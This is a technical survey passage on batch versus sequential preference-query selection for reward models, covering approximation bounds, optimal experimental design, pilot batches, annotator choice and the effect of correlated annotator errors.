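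Chen and Krause's claim that batches sometimes lose little compared with a sequential strategy needs qualification. According to Esfandiari and colleagues, Chen and Krause's 2013 paper proves a bound only against strategies with the same batch size b, and the bound against sequential strategies comes from Chen's 2017 doctoral thesis. In that bound, the loss factor grows more slowly than b but still as a power of b.

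Both results assume strong adaptive monotonicity and strong adaptive submodularity. Strong monotonicity requires that no possible answer lower the value, while the ordinary version requires only that answers not lower it on average. Removed mass probably meets both strong conditions, because it depends only on the answers observed so far and no answer can restore mass.

### The cost of finishing

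The threshold problem is about how many queries the learner needs to finish. Its general version is minimum-cost coverage, in which the learner keeps asking until the objective reaches a target Q, whatever the answers, and tries to keep the expected number of queries low. Wolsey proved in 1982 that, for ordinary sets and whole-number values, greedy selection picks at most 1 + ln Q times the minimum number of items.

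For the adaptive version, Golovin and Krause originally claimed the same factor of 1 + ln Q when the objective is adaptive submodular. In 2017, Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the proof, and Golovin and Krause replaced the factor with (1 + ln Q)². Esfandiari and colleagues then proved a factor of roughly ln(nQ), which has a single logarithm but grows with the pool size n. In *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022), Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan proved a factor of 4(1 + ln Q), which does not depend on n.

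The constant of 4 may be too high, but it cannot be as low as 1. Harris and Nagarajan (2024) give a counterexample with four queries in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*. Each of four hidden bits is 1 with probability 0.28, and the learner stops at its first positive answer. Query a is positive if bit 1 or bit 2 is 1, query b if bit 3 or bit 4 is 1, and query c if bit 1 or bit 3 is 1. These three queries cost 1 each. Query d is always positive but costs 3.6.

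At the start, a, b and c are equally likely to succeed, so a greedy learner may begin with c, and a tiny change in the costs forces it to. But c overlaps with both of the others, so if it fails, a and b each have only one untested bit left, and greedy selection asks both before asking d. The best strategy asks a and b, which together test all four bits, and then d. Its expected cost is 2.50, against 2.88 for greedy selection, a ratio of 1.15. A computer search over larger instances found a ratio of 1.3.

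The 2017 replacement is also wrong. In these instances Q = 1, so the factor (1 + ln Q)² would equal 1 and greedy selection would have to be optimal, which it isn't. If a single constant must cover every Q, the best factor for greedy selection is therefore between 1.3 and 4 times (1 + ln Q).

One difficulty is that stopping at a target caps the objective. Esfandiari and colleagues show that an adaptive submodular objective can lose this property when capped, although Golovin and Krause stated that it keeps it. For example, suppose another query has two equally likely answers. After the first answer, query e gains exactly 5, and after the second, it gains 10 or nothing with equal chances. Its average gain is 5 both before and after the learner sees the answer. With a cap of 1, its average gain is 0.75 beforehand and rises to 1 after the first answer.

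The 63% guarantee for a fixed number of queries still holds, but the bound for EC² is less secure. Golovin and colleagues' factor of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 seems to depend on the original coverage claim. Replacing that claim with Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem gives a factor of 4(1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)), which is four times as large.

For coverage in batches, Esfandiari and colleagues show that a version of their semi-adaptive algorithm keeps the factor of roughly ln(nQ), multiplied by 1/(1 − ε), and with high probability finishes in O(log n · log(nQ)) rounds.

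### What each extra round buys

Those results let the number of rounds grow with the problem, but a manager may be limited to a fixed number, such as four. Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, study this case for problems with s possible scenarios, such as s candidates for w. With r rounds, their algorithm needs at most on the order of s^(1/r) (log s + r log Q) times as many queries as the best sequential strategy. They also prove that some problems require at least on the order of s^(1/r)/(r² log s) times as many. The threshold problem follows the same pattern. With 1,024 positions, one round takes 102 times as many queries as asking sequentially, two rounds take 6.2 times as many, and five rounds take 1.5 times as many.

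The simplest of their hard problems has 1,024 boxes, one of which contains a prize. Ten further queries each reveal one binary digit of that box's number. A learner with two rounds asks for all ten digits, then opens the right box, using 11 queries in total. With one round, the learner has to fix the order of the boxes in advance and opens about 512 on average. For larger r, the construction nests this problem in a tree, so that the digits found at each level determine which digits to ask for at the next.

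If the outcomes of the queries are independent, the cost ratio does not depend on the number of scenarios. Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna (2018), in *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity*, proved that it is Q^(1/r), up to logarithmic factors. Preference answers are correlated because they all depend on the same w, so the result for correlated queries applies instead.

In practice, a few rounds may be enough. Ghuge and colleagues tested their algorithm on identifying the true scenario, with about 400 scenarios from real data and 10,000 synthetic ones, and about six rounds did as well as full adaptivity. However, their rounds are more flexible than a batch of preference queries. In each round the learner fixes an order for the queries and asks them in turn until a stopping rule applies, so it may not ask them all. They can convert the method to fixed sets, but the guarantee then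 allows a failure probability η and multiplies the expected number of queries by r/η, where r is the number of rounds. With six rounds and a 10% chance of failure, that factor is 60.

### Imitating a sequential learner

Another approach is to simulate what a sequential learner would ask and choose a batch similar to those queries. In *Batch Active Learning via Coordinated Matching*, Azimi, Fern and colleagues (2012) developed this for classifiers, where it is known as simulation matching. The program lets a sequential learner choose a query, draws an answer from the current belief, updates the belief as if the answer were real, and continues until it has b queries. It runs this simulation many times to get many sets of b queries.

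It then looks for the batch closest to these sets. To measure closeness, it pairs each query in the batch with a different query in a simulated set so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, then adds up these totals over all the sets. Because the pairing is one to one, a batch of near-copies matches badly whenever the sequential learner spreads out its queries. Finding the closest batch is NP-hard, so the program starts with all the simulated queries and repeatedly drops the one whose removal worsens the match least, until b are left.

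This greedy removal has a proven bound only on the matching distance, and a batch that matches closely need not be a good one. On the threshold problem, with positions scaled to run from 0 to 1, three steps of bisection query ½, then ¼ or ¾, then an odd multiple of ⅛, which gives four equally likely sets of queries. The batch with the smallest squared distance to these sets is ⅜, ½ and ⅝. It yields 1.81 bits, whereas evenly spaced queries at ¼, ½ and ¾ yield 2. The sequential learner gets 3 bits because it uses each answer to choose the next query, which a fixed batch cannot do even if it copies the query positions. The method also has the problems of relying on distance, including dependence on units.

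Azimi and colleagues report good results on eight benchmark classification datasets, so the mismatch may often be small. The approach also works with any sequential rule that runs fast enough to simulate.

### Finding the best of many options

Sometimes the goal is to find the best of a fixed list of responses, which doesn't require learning w. Suppose there are 64 responses with a definite order of quality, and every comparison is correct. A sequential learner needs 63 comparisons, since every response but the best must lose at least once.

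A knockout tournament also takes 63 comparisons, in only six rounds of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Batching adds no comparisons here, because the pairs in each round can be compared independently. With two rounds, the learner can split the responses into 13 groups of about five, compare every pair within each group, and then compare every pair of group winners, for 204 comparisons in total. With one round, it has to compare all 2,016 pairs, because any two responses it leaves uncompared could be the top two.

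Ranking all 64 is harder to do in parallel. There are about 2^296 possible orders, so even a learner that asks one at a time needs at least 296 comparisons in the worst case. A standard sorting network, which fixes its comparisons in advance, takes 543 comparisons in 21 rounds. Doing it in a single round again takes all 2,016 comparisons.

Fixed batches lose moderately more when answers are noisy. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the learner can ask every comparison in the knockout seven times and take the majority, which makes the chance of eliminating the best response about 1.6%. That takes 441 answers but still only six rounds. A sequential learner could stop each comparison once one side has four votes, which takes 4.4 answers on average, or about 280 in all. These figures assume that errors are independent, even across repeats of the same comparison.

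In the dueling bandit problem, the learner is also penalized whenever it shows someone a poor option, which makes a single large round even less attractive. Comparing all pairs shows the worst response 63 times, while a knockout shows it once, or seven times with the repeats.

### Which losses can occur with preference queries

The threshold loss can occur with preference queries. Suppose a person cares about speed and comfort, both weights are positive, and only their ratio is unknown. Every useful query then tests whether the ratio is above or below some value. If the answers are correct, the table for 1,024 positions applies exactly.

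With more features, a batch can earn more. Once a first answer has confined w to one side, b noise-free queries about d weights can divide the remaining candidates into at most

C(b, 0) + C(b, 1) + … + C(b, d − 1)

parts, where C(b, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries from b. For d = 2 this is b + 1, as in the threshold problem. The base-2 logarithm of the number of parts is the most information the batch can provide:

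| Weights | Batch of 3 | Batch of 10 | Batch of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 bits | 3.5 bits | 5.0 bits |
| 4 | 3.0 bits | 7.5 bits | 12.1 bits |
| 8 | 3.0 bits | 9.9 bits | 21.4 bits |

A sequential learner with a free choice of ψ gets one full bit from every query, because some query always splits a continuous belief evenly. (As ψ turns gradually into −ψ, the forecast moves from p̄ to 1 − p̄ and must pass one half on the way.) With four weights, any batch of ten queries, however diverse, loses at least a quarter of the information that ten sequential queries would provide, and any batch of 30 loses at least 60%. With thousands of features, as in a language model's reward model, batches of this size may still lose information, but the counting argument no longer implies that they must.

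The hidden-bags result does not apply to preference queries in its original form, because it relies on one answer revealing a whole bag, while a preference answer has only two outcomes. The result also cannot hold for removed mass if the pool contains a balanced query, because that query alone removes half of the removable mass. But when loss is measured by the number of queries needed to finish, two weights are enough to produce the same kind of loss.

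Preference queries can, in principle, produce nested problems like those of Ghuge and colleagues. Suppose 1,024 candidates for w form 32 groups of 32. Five queries reveal the group, and each group has five more queries that reveal the position within it and are useless for the other groups. Two batches of five identify w, which is the same ten queries a sequential learner would need. A single batch has to include the five group queries and all 160 within-group queries, 165 in total. With as many features as candidates, some choice of ψ produces any pattern of answers, so preference queries can reproduce this problem exactly.

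But that example depends on a restricted pool. If the learner could choose any ψ, ten fixed queries would reveal the ten digits of the candidate's number, and one batch would do as well as asking one at a time. Nobody appears to have shown whether the pools in real labelling projects have this nested structure. It seems most plausible where people differ in kind. For example, a question about the style of code examples is informative only for people who want code at all.

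## Estimation-error guarantees from optimal design

The guarantees so far compare one strategy with another. None of them bounds the error of the finished reward model, which may be large even with the best available strategy. Statisticians who design experiments instead calculate how precisely each set of queries would determine w, and choose the most precise set. This needs little or no knowledge of the answers, so it suits batches well.

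### The information matrix

For a given query, let p be the probability that the person picks ξ_A. The information matrix adds up one term for every answer:

V = Σ p(1 − p)ψψᵀ

The d × d matrix ψψᵀ represents the combination of features the query tests, and p(1 − p) is the same weight we used to adapt the Gaussian formula to two-option answers. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues conclude from this formula that a good comparison has a large ψ and an answer that is not almost certain in advance.

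Suppose the learner fits w by maximum likelihood, which means taking the ŵ that makes the collected answers most probable. With many answers, the errors in ŵ have a covariance of about V⁻¹. For any pair of options with feature difference x, the predicted reward difference ŵ·x then has a standard error of

√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

Proofs that hold for a finite number of answers use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

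|x·(ŵ − w)| ≤ √(xᵀV⁻¹x) × √((ŵ − w)ᵀV(ŵ − w))

The last factor is the same for every x and, with high probability, is of order √d up to logarithms. The choice of queries therefore affects the bound mainly through the first factor.

For example, with two features and all the weights p(1 − p) set to 1 for simplicity, ten labels on the first feature give V = diag(10, 0). This matrix has no inverse because the labels give no information about the second feature's weight. Programs usually avoid this by adding a regulariser to V, here the identity matrix I.

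| Ten labels | V | det(V + I) | Standard error, first weight | Standard error, second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first feature | diag(10, 0) | 11 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Five on each feature | diag(5, 5) | 36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Real preference answers provide less information than this. With the correct weight of ¼ for evenly balanced queries, bringing both standard errors down to 0.1 takes 800 answers.

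### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

A D-optimal design maximises det V. The region of plausible values for w has a volume proportional to 1/√det V, so this design minimises that volume. (For numerical answers, log det(V + I) is twice the joint information gain.) A G-optimal design minimises the largest standard error over the queries in the pool.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria give the same design if the weights are constant and the labels can be divided among queries in any proportions. With weights of 1 and n labels, the largest value of xᵀV⁻¹x under that design is d/n, the lowest any design can achieve. In the example, d/n is 2/10, which matches the 1/5 that V = diag(5, 5) gives for each feature.

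With d features, an optimal design also never needs more than d(d+1)/2 different queries, however large the pool is. That is 3 queries for 2 features and 666 for 36. With a large budget, a project would send each of these queries to many annotators.

### Fixing every query before the first answer

If people answered with numbers whose noise level was constant, V would depend only on the ψ vectors. Earlier answers could not improve the choice of later queries, so a project could send all its queries in one batch without losing anything.

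In the threshold problem, by contrast, a single batch needed 102 times as many queries as asking in sequence. The difference comes from the weight p(1 − p), the only part of V that depends on w. This weight is 0.25 for a reward gap of 0, 0.197 for a gap of 1, 0.045 for a gap of 3 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. If no gap in the pool exceeds 1, a design that ignores the weights needs at most 27% more labels than the best design to guarantee the same largest standard error. For gaps of up to 3 it may need 5.5 times as many, and for gaps of up to 5, 38 times as many. Batching therefore needs the fewest extra labels when people's answers are noisy. The threshold problem is the opposite extreme, because without noise only queries right beside the threshold have any weight.

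In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) fix the whole design in advance. In their method, Dope, a person ranks lists of K answers, and a preference query is the case K = 2. They extend Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem to such lists, compute the D-optimal proportions and draw queries at random in those proportions. They replace the unknown weights with a lower limit, which loosens the bounds by a constant factor. They also tried a more adaptive design but saw no benefit for pairs.

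The lower limit holds because w and the features of every answer are assumed to have length at most 1. Under this assumption, no reward gap can exceed 2, so people pick the better of two answers at most 88% of the time. In many real comparisons they pick it more often than that, and allowing larger gaps would make the constant worse.

For pairs, optimal design gives a bound on the largest squared error in a predicted reward difference that shrinks in proportion to d²/n, up to logarithmic factors. Random selection has no such bound. Suppose one candidate query in 1,000 tests comfort and the rest test speed. A thousand random queries would include about one on comfort, while the optimal design would use half of its labels on comfort. Mukherjee and colleagues use a similar example.

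Their bound on ranking mistakes is less useful for small budgets. The expected number of misordered pairs is at most a sum with one term for each pair:

exp(−Δ²n / (CK⁴d) + d)

Δ is the pair's reward gap and C is an unspecified constant. The term starts at e^d and falls below 1 only when n exceeds CK⁴d²/Δ². For 36 features, pairs with a gap of 0.5 and C = 1, that takes about 83,000 answers. Dope may work well with far fewer answers, but this theorem does not show it.

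*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) also selects a whole dataset in advance by optimal design, and proves that its method is optimal in the worst case. This does not guarantee that the design is the best one for any particular w.

### A pilot batch followed by a large one

When reward gaps are large, the best design depends on w, which the learner is trying to estimate. A design computed from a guess at w is called locally optimal, and the review *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* notes that such designs need good initial estimates. A sequential learner can keep improving its guess. For instance, *Greedy Active Learning Algorithm for Logistic Regression Models* (2018) gives an algorithm that selects data points using the information matrix at the current estimate.

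A batched learner can instead send out a small pilot batch designed without regard to the weights, estimate w from the answers, and design one large batch around that estimate. This takes two rounds in total.

In theory, the pilot can be a very small part of the total. *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* (2026) proves for classifiers that the estimated design approaches the best one if the pilot keeps growing while its share of all labels shrinks to zero. For example, the pilot could grow as the square root of the total, which would mean 100 out of 10,000 labels. *Double machine learning and design in batch adaptive experiments* (2023) has a related result for experiments that measure a treatment's effect. If the design in each batch converges quickly enough, the final estimate is as precise as if the experimenter had used the ideal design from the start.

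Both results concern very large samples. With smaller samples, in a different statistical problem, *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) used a third of its observations as a pilot and did not reliably achieve the predicted gain of about 5%. Because that gain was so small, a modest error in the pilot was enough to cancel much of it.

A poor pilot estimate can do far more harm when people answer consistently. Suppose there are two features, every ψ has length 1, and w has length s, so s is the largest possible reward gap. The queries with the most weight are perpendicular to w. If the pilot estimate is off by an angle θ, queries that look balanced will have a gap of s × sin θ. The table gives their weight as a share of the maximum.

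| Largest reward gap, s | Pilot off by 10° | Pilot off by 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 94% |
| 3 | 94% | 60% |
| 10 | 51% | 3% |

In the last case, 1,000 answers in the second batch have the same total weight as 27 balanced ones. A sequential learner would soon detect that the answers were all going the same way and choose better queries, but the batched learner can't do this until it has collected all 1,000 answers.

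Such a bad pilot is unlikely with two features, because consistent answers also make the pilot more accurate. If 20 pilot queries point in random directions, the standard error of the estimated angle is about 7° when s = 10 and 37° when s = 1. An error of that size leaves the second batch with 69% of the maximum weight when s = 10 and 91% when s = 1.

A small pilot offers much less protection when the reward model has many features. A thousand answers cannot determine 4,096 weights because V would have no inverse, so the estimate would depend heavily on the regulariser. A language-model project would need a much larger pilot or a reward model with fewer features.

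Error formulas for independent samples don't automatically apply when the learner pools the two batches. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) notes that the second-stage answers are independent only conditional on the pilot, because the pilot determined the design they all share.

### Starting a new round when the determinant has grown

A project that can run more than two rounds needs a rule for when to update. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, borrow one called lazy updating from the theory of linear bandits. The program adds pairs to the batch until the determinant exceeds (1 + C) times its value at the last update, and only then collects labels and re-estimates w.

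With one feature, ψ = 1, a unit regulariser and C = 1, the determinant is 1 plus the number of labels. Because it must double in each round, the batches contain about 1, 2, 4, 8, ... queries, and 1,000 labels take about ten rounds. Bıyık and Sadigh similarly suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later.

In general, if no ψ is longer than 1, the determinant starts at 1 and cannot exceed (1 + n/d)^d after n labels. Each round multiplies it by at least 1 + C, so

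number of rounds ≤ d × log(1 + n/d) / log(1 + C)

For five features and C = 1, the limit is about 38 rounds for 1,000 labels, 55 for 10,000 and 71 for 100,000. Multiplying the number of labels by ten adds only about 17 rounds. For 4,096 features and 1,000 labels, the limit is about 1,290 rounds, which is more than the 1,000 rounds needed to ask one query at a time.

The rule uses Σψψᵀ without the weights, so unlike Esfandiari and colleagues' closing rule, it doesn't require simulated answers to determine when to close a batch. Leaving out the weights loosens the error bound, which contains a factor κ, the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). κ is about 22 for gaps of up to 3 and about 150 for gaps of up to 5.

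In Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' setting, the program must also learn to produce good trajectories, and they bound its regret, the total reward it loses along the way compared with the best behaviour. Over T iterations, the regret is at most of order

√((1 + C) κ d³ T log³(dT/δ))

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Their version that updates after every comparison has the same bound without the factor 1 + C. With C = 1, waiting therefore raises the bound by 41%. Raising C to 9 cuts the limit for 1,000 labels and five features from 38 rounds to about 12, and makes the bound 3.2 times as large as without waiting. These are comparisons between two upper bounds, and the actual losses could differ by more or less.

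The program doesn't have to label every pair it collects. It selects pairs by greedy D-optimal selection and stops once the determinant is as large as it would be if each pair had been labelled once. Suppose a batch contains nine pairs that test speed and one that tests comfort. Labelling all ten gives a determinant of 10 × 2 = 20. Four labels on speed and three on comfort also give 5 × 4 = 20, so seven labels are enough. This saving requires asking the comfort query three times and getting answers with independent errors.

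No theorem guarantees a large saving, because some problems require a number of queries proportional to T to keep regret at order √T. In a cart-pole balancing test with simulated preferences, the version with optimal design used far fewer queries than the others and reached the highest reward.

### Designing for the right winner in every pair

D-optimal and G-optimal designs reduce uncertainty about rewards even where it no longer matters. If the estimated reward gap is 5 with a standard error of 1, the learner already knows which option is better. It doesn't know this for a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore divide each standard error by the gap. Their design minimises the largest value, over all queries in the pool, of

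√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) / |w·ψ|

Suppose 100 queries each test a different weight, and 99 of the weights are 1 while the last is 0.1. A D-optimal design divides the answers evenly among the queries, so it needs about 361,000 answers to put every weight at least three standard errors from zero. Zhao and Jun's objective needs about 8,100, with 44% of them going to the query that tests the 0.1 weight.

This objective makes sense if the aim is to get every pair right, however close the options are. But with a weight of 0.1, people choose the better option only 52% of the time, and a developer may not care which one the reward model scores higher. An exact tie would need infinitely many labels, so the theory assumes there are none.

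The best design again depends on w, and Zhao and Jun's main algorithm approaches it in batches:

1. A warm-up batch follows a G-optimal design and gives a first estimate of w.
2. In each later round, the algorithm designs a batch around the latest estimate, collects all its labels and fits w again.
3. It removes the queries whose winner is now clear from its list of open cases, and halves the gap that it tries to resolve.
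4. When no open cases are left, it asks all the queries from these later rounds again in one final batch, and estimates w from those answers alone.

If the smallest gap in the pool is 0.1, the analysis allows for about six main rounds. The final batch is necessary because the proof's confidence bound requires queries to be chosen independently of the answers used in the estimate. This batch doubles the number of queries in the main rounds. Its answers must also have errors independent of those in the earlier ones, which they won't if annotators remember and repeat what they said before.

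Let ρ* be the square of the objective's best value when V is averaged over the labels. The number of labels the algorithm needs is at most on the order of

(number of rounds) × (ρ* + ρ₀) × (logarithmic factor) + (warm-up)

The term ρ₀ depends on the largest standard error, not on the gaps. Zhao and Jun describe the bound as the first for active preference learning that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. They also prove that any strategy that reliably gets every pair right, including a sequential one, needs a number of labels at least proportional to ρ*. The constant separating ρ* from this lower limit is about 2.8 for gaps of up to 3 and about 2,750 for gaps of up to 10.

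Judged by the leading term alone, a batched method comes within constant and logarithmic factors of the best sequential strategy. In practice, the warm-up needs too many answers for this guarantee to be useful. For five features, 1,000 queries, gaps of up to 3 and a 5% chance of failure, the warm-up formula requires about five million answers. The algorithm also has to know a lower bound on p(1 − p) to calculate that number.

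Zhao and Jun offer a simpler method that needs no warm-up. It selects the query whose confidence interval extends furthest past zero on the side opposite its estimate. They prove its advantage only for a family of examples like the one with 100 weights. The method also selects one query at a time, and a batch of its top choices could contain near-copies, as in top-score selection.

### Choosing the annotator together with the query

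Annotators differ in reliability, which the standard model can represent by replacing w·ψ with βw·ψ. An annotator with β = 0 guesses, and one with a large β almost always picks the option with the higher reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let β vary by topic as well, since someone may judge legal answers well and medical ones badly. Their algorithm chooses the query and the annotator together. An answer now adds β²p(1 − p)ψψᵀ to the information matrix, and the pair that increases the determinant most is the one with the highest value of

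β² p(1 − p) × ψᵀV⁻¹ψ

A less reliable annotator is sometimes the better choice. For a reward gap of 2, an annotator with β = 3 contributes about a fifth as much information as one with β = 1, because the more reliable annotator's answer is almost certain in advance. For a gap of 0.2, the more reliable annotator contributes about eight times as much. So the algorithm tends to send close comparisons to the more reliable annotators and leave clear ones to the rest.

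This result holds only when the goal is to estimate w itself. Occasional mistakes on a clear comparison help show how large the reward gap is, which a perfect annotator's answers cannot do. If a developer only wants to know which option is better, the more reliable annotator is always at least as useful.

Liu and colleagues prove that as the number of answers grows, the error of ŵ approaches the error of the D-optimal design for the true w. Their theorem covers the algorithm that updates after each answer. They also bound the reward lost by a cautious policy that picks responses by the lower end of their estimated reward. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for T answers, up to logarithmic factors.

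The batched version selects the K highest-scoring pairs of query and annotator before each update. The theorem does not cover this top-score selection. In a simulation with five features, 20 annotators and 1,000 answers, the average error was 1.25 when K was 1, 1.29 when K was 50 and 1.35 when K was 100, while computing time fell from 1,001 seconds to 28 and then 18. Batching increased the error only slightly in this simulation, but a problem with five features is an easy test.

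In the same simulation, with annotators picked at random and queries selected one at a time, the average error was 1.48 when the design used the weights p(1 − p) and 1.84 when it ignored them.

Liu and colleagues also ran the method on PRISM, a dataset of real people's ratings of language-model responses. They estimated β for 14 groups of annotators on 22 topics, then chose 5,000 comparisons. With batches of 50, when the resulting reward model picked the best of several responses, its picks had an average human score of 69.7, against 68.7 for random selection. With batches of 100, the scores were 69.8 and 69.3. The gains are statistically significant but small.

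### What the error bounds take for granted

All four theories assume that φ is fixed and known, that the answer model is correct, and that errors are independent once the queries are chosen. They differ in the details:

| Work | Answer model | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Logistic, extended to rankings of K answers | w and all features have length at most 1 |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Logistic | Known limits on the lengths of w and the features; a method that finds near-optimal behaviour for any given reward |
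| Zhao and Jun | Logistic for the optimality result | No exact ties; a known lower limit on p(1 − p) |
| Liu and colleagues | Logistic, with a reliability β for each annotator and topic | β is known |

For reward models whose φ changes during training, Liu and colleagues suggest replacing ψ with the gradient of the predicted reward difference. This treats the network as approximately linear near its current parameters. They leave guarantees for this approach as an open problem, and they note in a later survey that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are.

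If the answer model is wrong, the estimate has an error that more labels don't remove and that V does not include. Optimal designs can also make this error harder to notice because they use few different queries. In the two-feature example, a design that never tests speed and comfort together would not reveal that someone dislikes speed only when the ride is uncomfortable.

Developers want an accurate reward model so that they can train a good language model with it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes that design objectives have mostly targeted the preferences or the reward model, and Zhao and Jun leave open how errors in the reward model affect the resulting language model.

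V can be a sum with one term per answer because the errors are assumed to be independent. If ten annotators misread the same instruction, V still gains ten terms and the calculated standard error still shrinks, but their mistakes do not average out.

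## When annotators' errors are repeated or shared

The information matrix V, Bayes' rule in the standard model, and the submodularity proof for joint information gain all assume that errors are independent. This assumption can fail in several ways, and each requires a different remedy.

| Kind of error | Example | What would provide fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | A slip of the finger | Any further answer, even to the same question |
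| Persistent | Someone misjudges one pair and always gives the same answer to it | A different question |
| Shared by similar queries | A truck hides the near miss in several versions of one scene | A question about a different scene |
| Shared by one annotator's answers | The annotator misread the instructions | Another annotator |
| Shared by one round | The interface has its two buttons the wrong way round, or a long session tires everyone | Another round, once someone has fixed the cause |

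Errors can cluster on certain queries and still be independent. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulates annotators whose mistakes depend on the trajectories they are shown. One makes more mistakes when the two trajectories in a query look alike. A learner that knew the error rate for each query could treat these mistakes as independent events with different probabilities. Another annotator's errors are shared, because a single rule makes it give the wrong answer to every query whose predicted reward gap is below a threshold.

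Such a rule would be especially harmful to active learning. Suppose it reverses the answers to the 10% of queries in a pool with the smallest predicted gaps. About 10% of the answers to randomly chosen queries would then be wrong. Volume removal would tend to get more wrong answers, because it favours queries with balanced forecasts, which often have small gaps. If a batch came entirely from that 10% of the pool, all its answers would be wrong.

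Shared errors are also hard to filter out. Li and colleagues tested RIME, a method that detects and removes suspect labels, on simulated control tasks with 10% to 40% of labels wrong. Some kinds of feature-dependent error badly hurt its performance, and in most settings a method with no filter did better. The filter probably misses shared mistakes because they are consistent with one another, whereas random mistakes contradict the other labels.

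### What a second answer is worth

In the earlier example with 90% accuracy, repeating a query added 0.21 bits if the errors in the two answers were independent. Let ρ be the correlation between those errors, so that ρ = 1 means the answers are always both right or both wrong.

| Correlation between errors, ρ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits added by the repeat | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 |

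So a near-copy of another query in the batch may be a useful check or a complete waste, depending on how annotators make mistakes, and we cannot tell which from the feature differences ψ.

Queries about different parts of w become more valuable when errors are shared, provided the learner's model accounts for the sharing. Suppose one query tests the first sign in w and another tests the second, and the two answers are both right with probability 0.9 and both wrong otherwise. The answers have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and only 0.47 bits remain once w is known, because the two errors always occur together. The gain is 1.53 bits, compared with 1.06 for independent errors. The answers leave each sign uncertain but determine whether the two signs are the same.

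A check question, whose correct answer the learner already knows, provides no information about w by itself. But if it shares its error with another query, it shows whether that query's answer is reversed. Adding it to one of the queries above raises the gain from 0.53 bits to 1 bit.

### Three wrong answers counted as three witnesses

A learner that wrongly assumes errors are independent can become too confident in a false conclusion. Suppose three near-identical queries are each answered with 80% accuracy, and all three answers are wrong. Starting from even odds, the learner multiplies the odds against the truth by 0.8/0.2 = 4 for each answer and reaches 4³, or 64 to 1. If the errors are fully shared, the three answers give only as much information as one, and the correct odds are 4 to 1 against the truth.

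This event is also much more common than the learner expects. Three independent errors have probability 0.2³ = 0.008, but a fully shared error has probability 0.2. With ten such queries, one batch in five would leave the learner with odds of about a million to one against the truth.

Real errors are usually neither independent nor fully shared. A standard formula covers the cases in between. If n errors have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as variable as the average of

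n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. This number is the effective sample size. Ten labels with ρ = 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7. A hundred count as 3.26, and no number of labels can count as more than 1/ρ, which is 3.33.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models that judged how two sentences were logically related. The correct answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would imply.

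The formula describes averages of standardised errors, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it gives the ratio of raw variances only if the error variances are equal. For repeated judgements of the same item, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates the correlation separately for items with correct and incorrect responses. Pooling the two would make an accurate judge's repeated judgements look highly correlated because it kept giving the right answer.

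A learner also can't simply put n_eff into Bayes' rule. Suppose that 30% of the time a single random draw determines all three errors in the example above, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation is 0.3 and n_eff is 1.9, which would give odds of 4^1.9, or about 13 to 1. The correct odds are 9 to 1. The two differ because the odds depend on how often all the answers are wrong together, and the average correlation doesn't determine that.

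### Which step of each guarantee fails

The proof of the guarantee for conditional greedy selection replaces H(I_e | w, I_A) with H(I_e | w), a step that fails when errors are repeated or shared. In the example with two signs, the second query gives 0.53 bits alone but adds 1 bit after the first. The check question adds nothing if asked first and 0.47 bits if asked later. These cases put the submodularity ratio at 0.53 or lower, so the 63% guarantee drops to 41% at best, even if the learner has the right error model. A learner that assumes errors are independent maximises the wrong quantity. It would calculate 0.74 bits for a repeated query when the true figure might be 0.53, and it would never select a check question.

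Volume removal may remove the probability mass on the true w. If the learner assumes noise-free answers, one mistake removes the true w permanently. Under the logistic formula, its probability never reaches zero, but ten shared errors at 80% accuracy produce the million-to-one odds above. None of the learner's 1,000 samples is then likely to be near the true w, so it will have little influence on the next batch. Later answers can restore the lost probability because the learner draws new samples after each round.

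Under Bıyık and Sadigh's theorem, a batch that wrongly eliminates most of the belief still counts as progress, because the theorem averages over the answers that the learner's own model predicts. The result of Golovin and Krause on which it relies does the same. Cuong and colleagues' guarantee for Gibbs error does allow dependent answers, but only if the prior includes the correct pattern of dependence.

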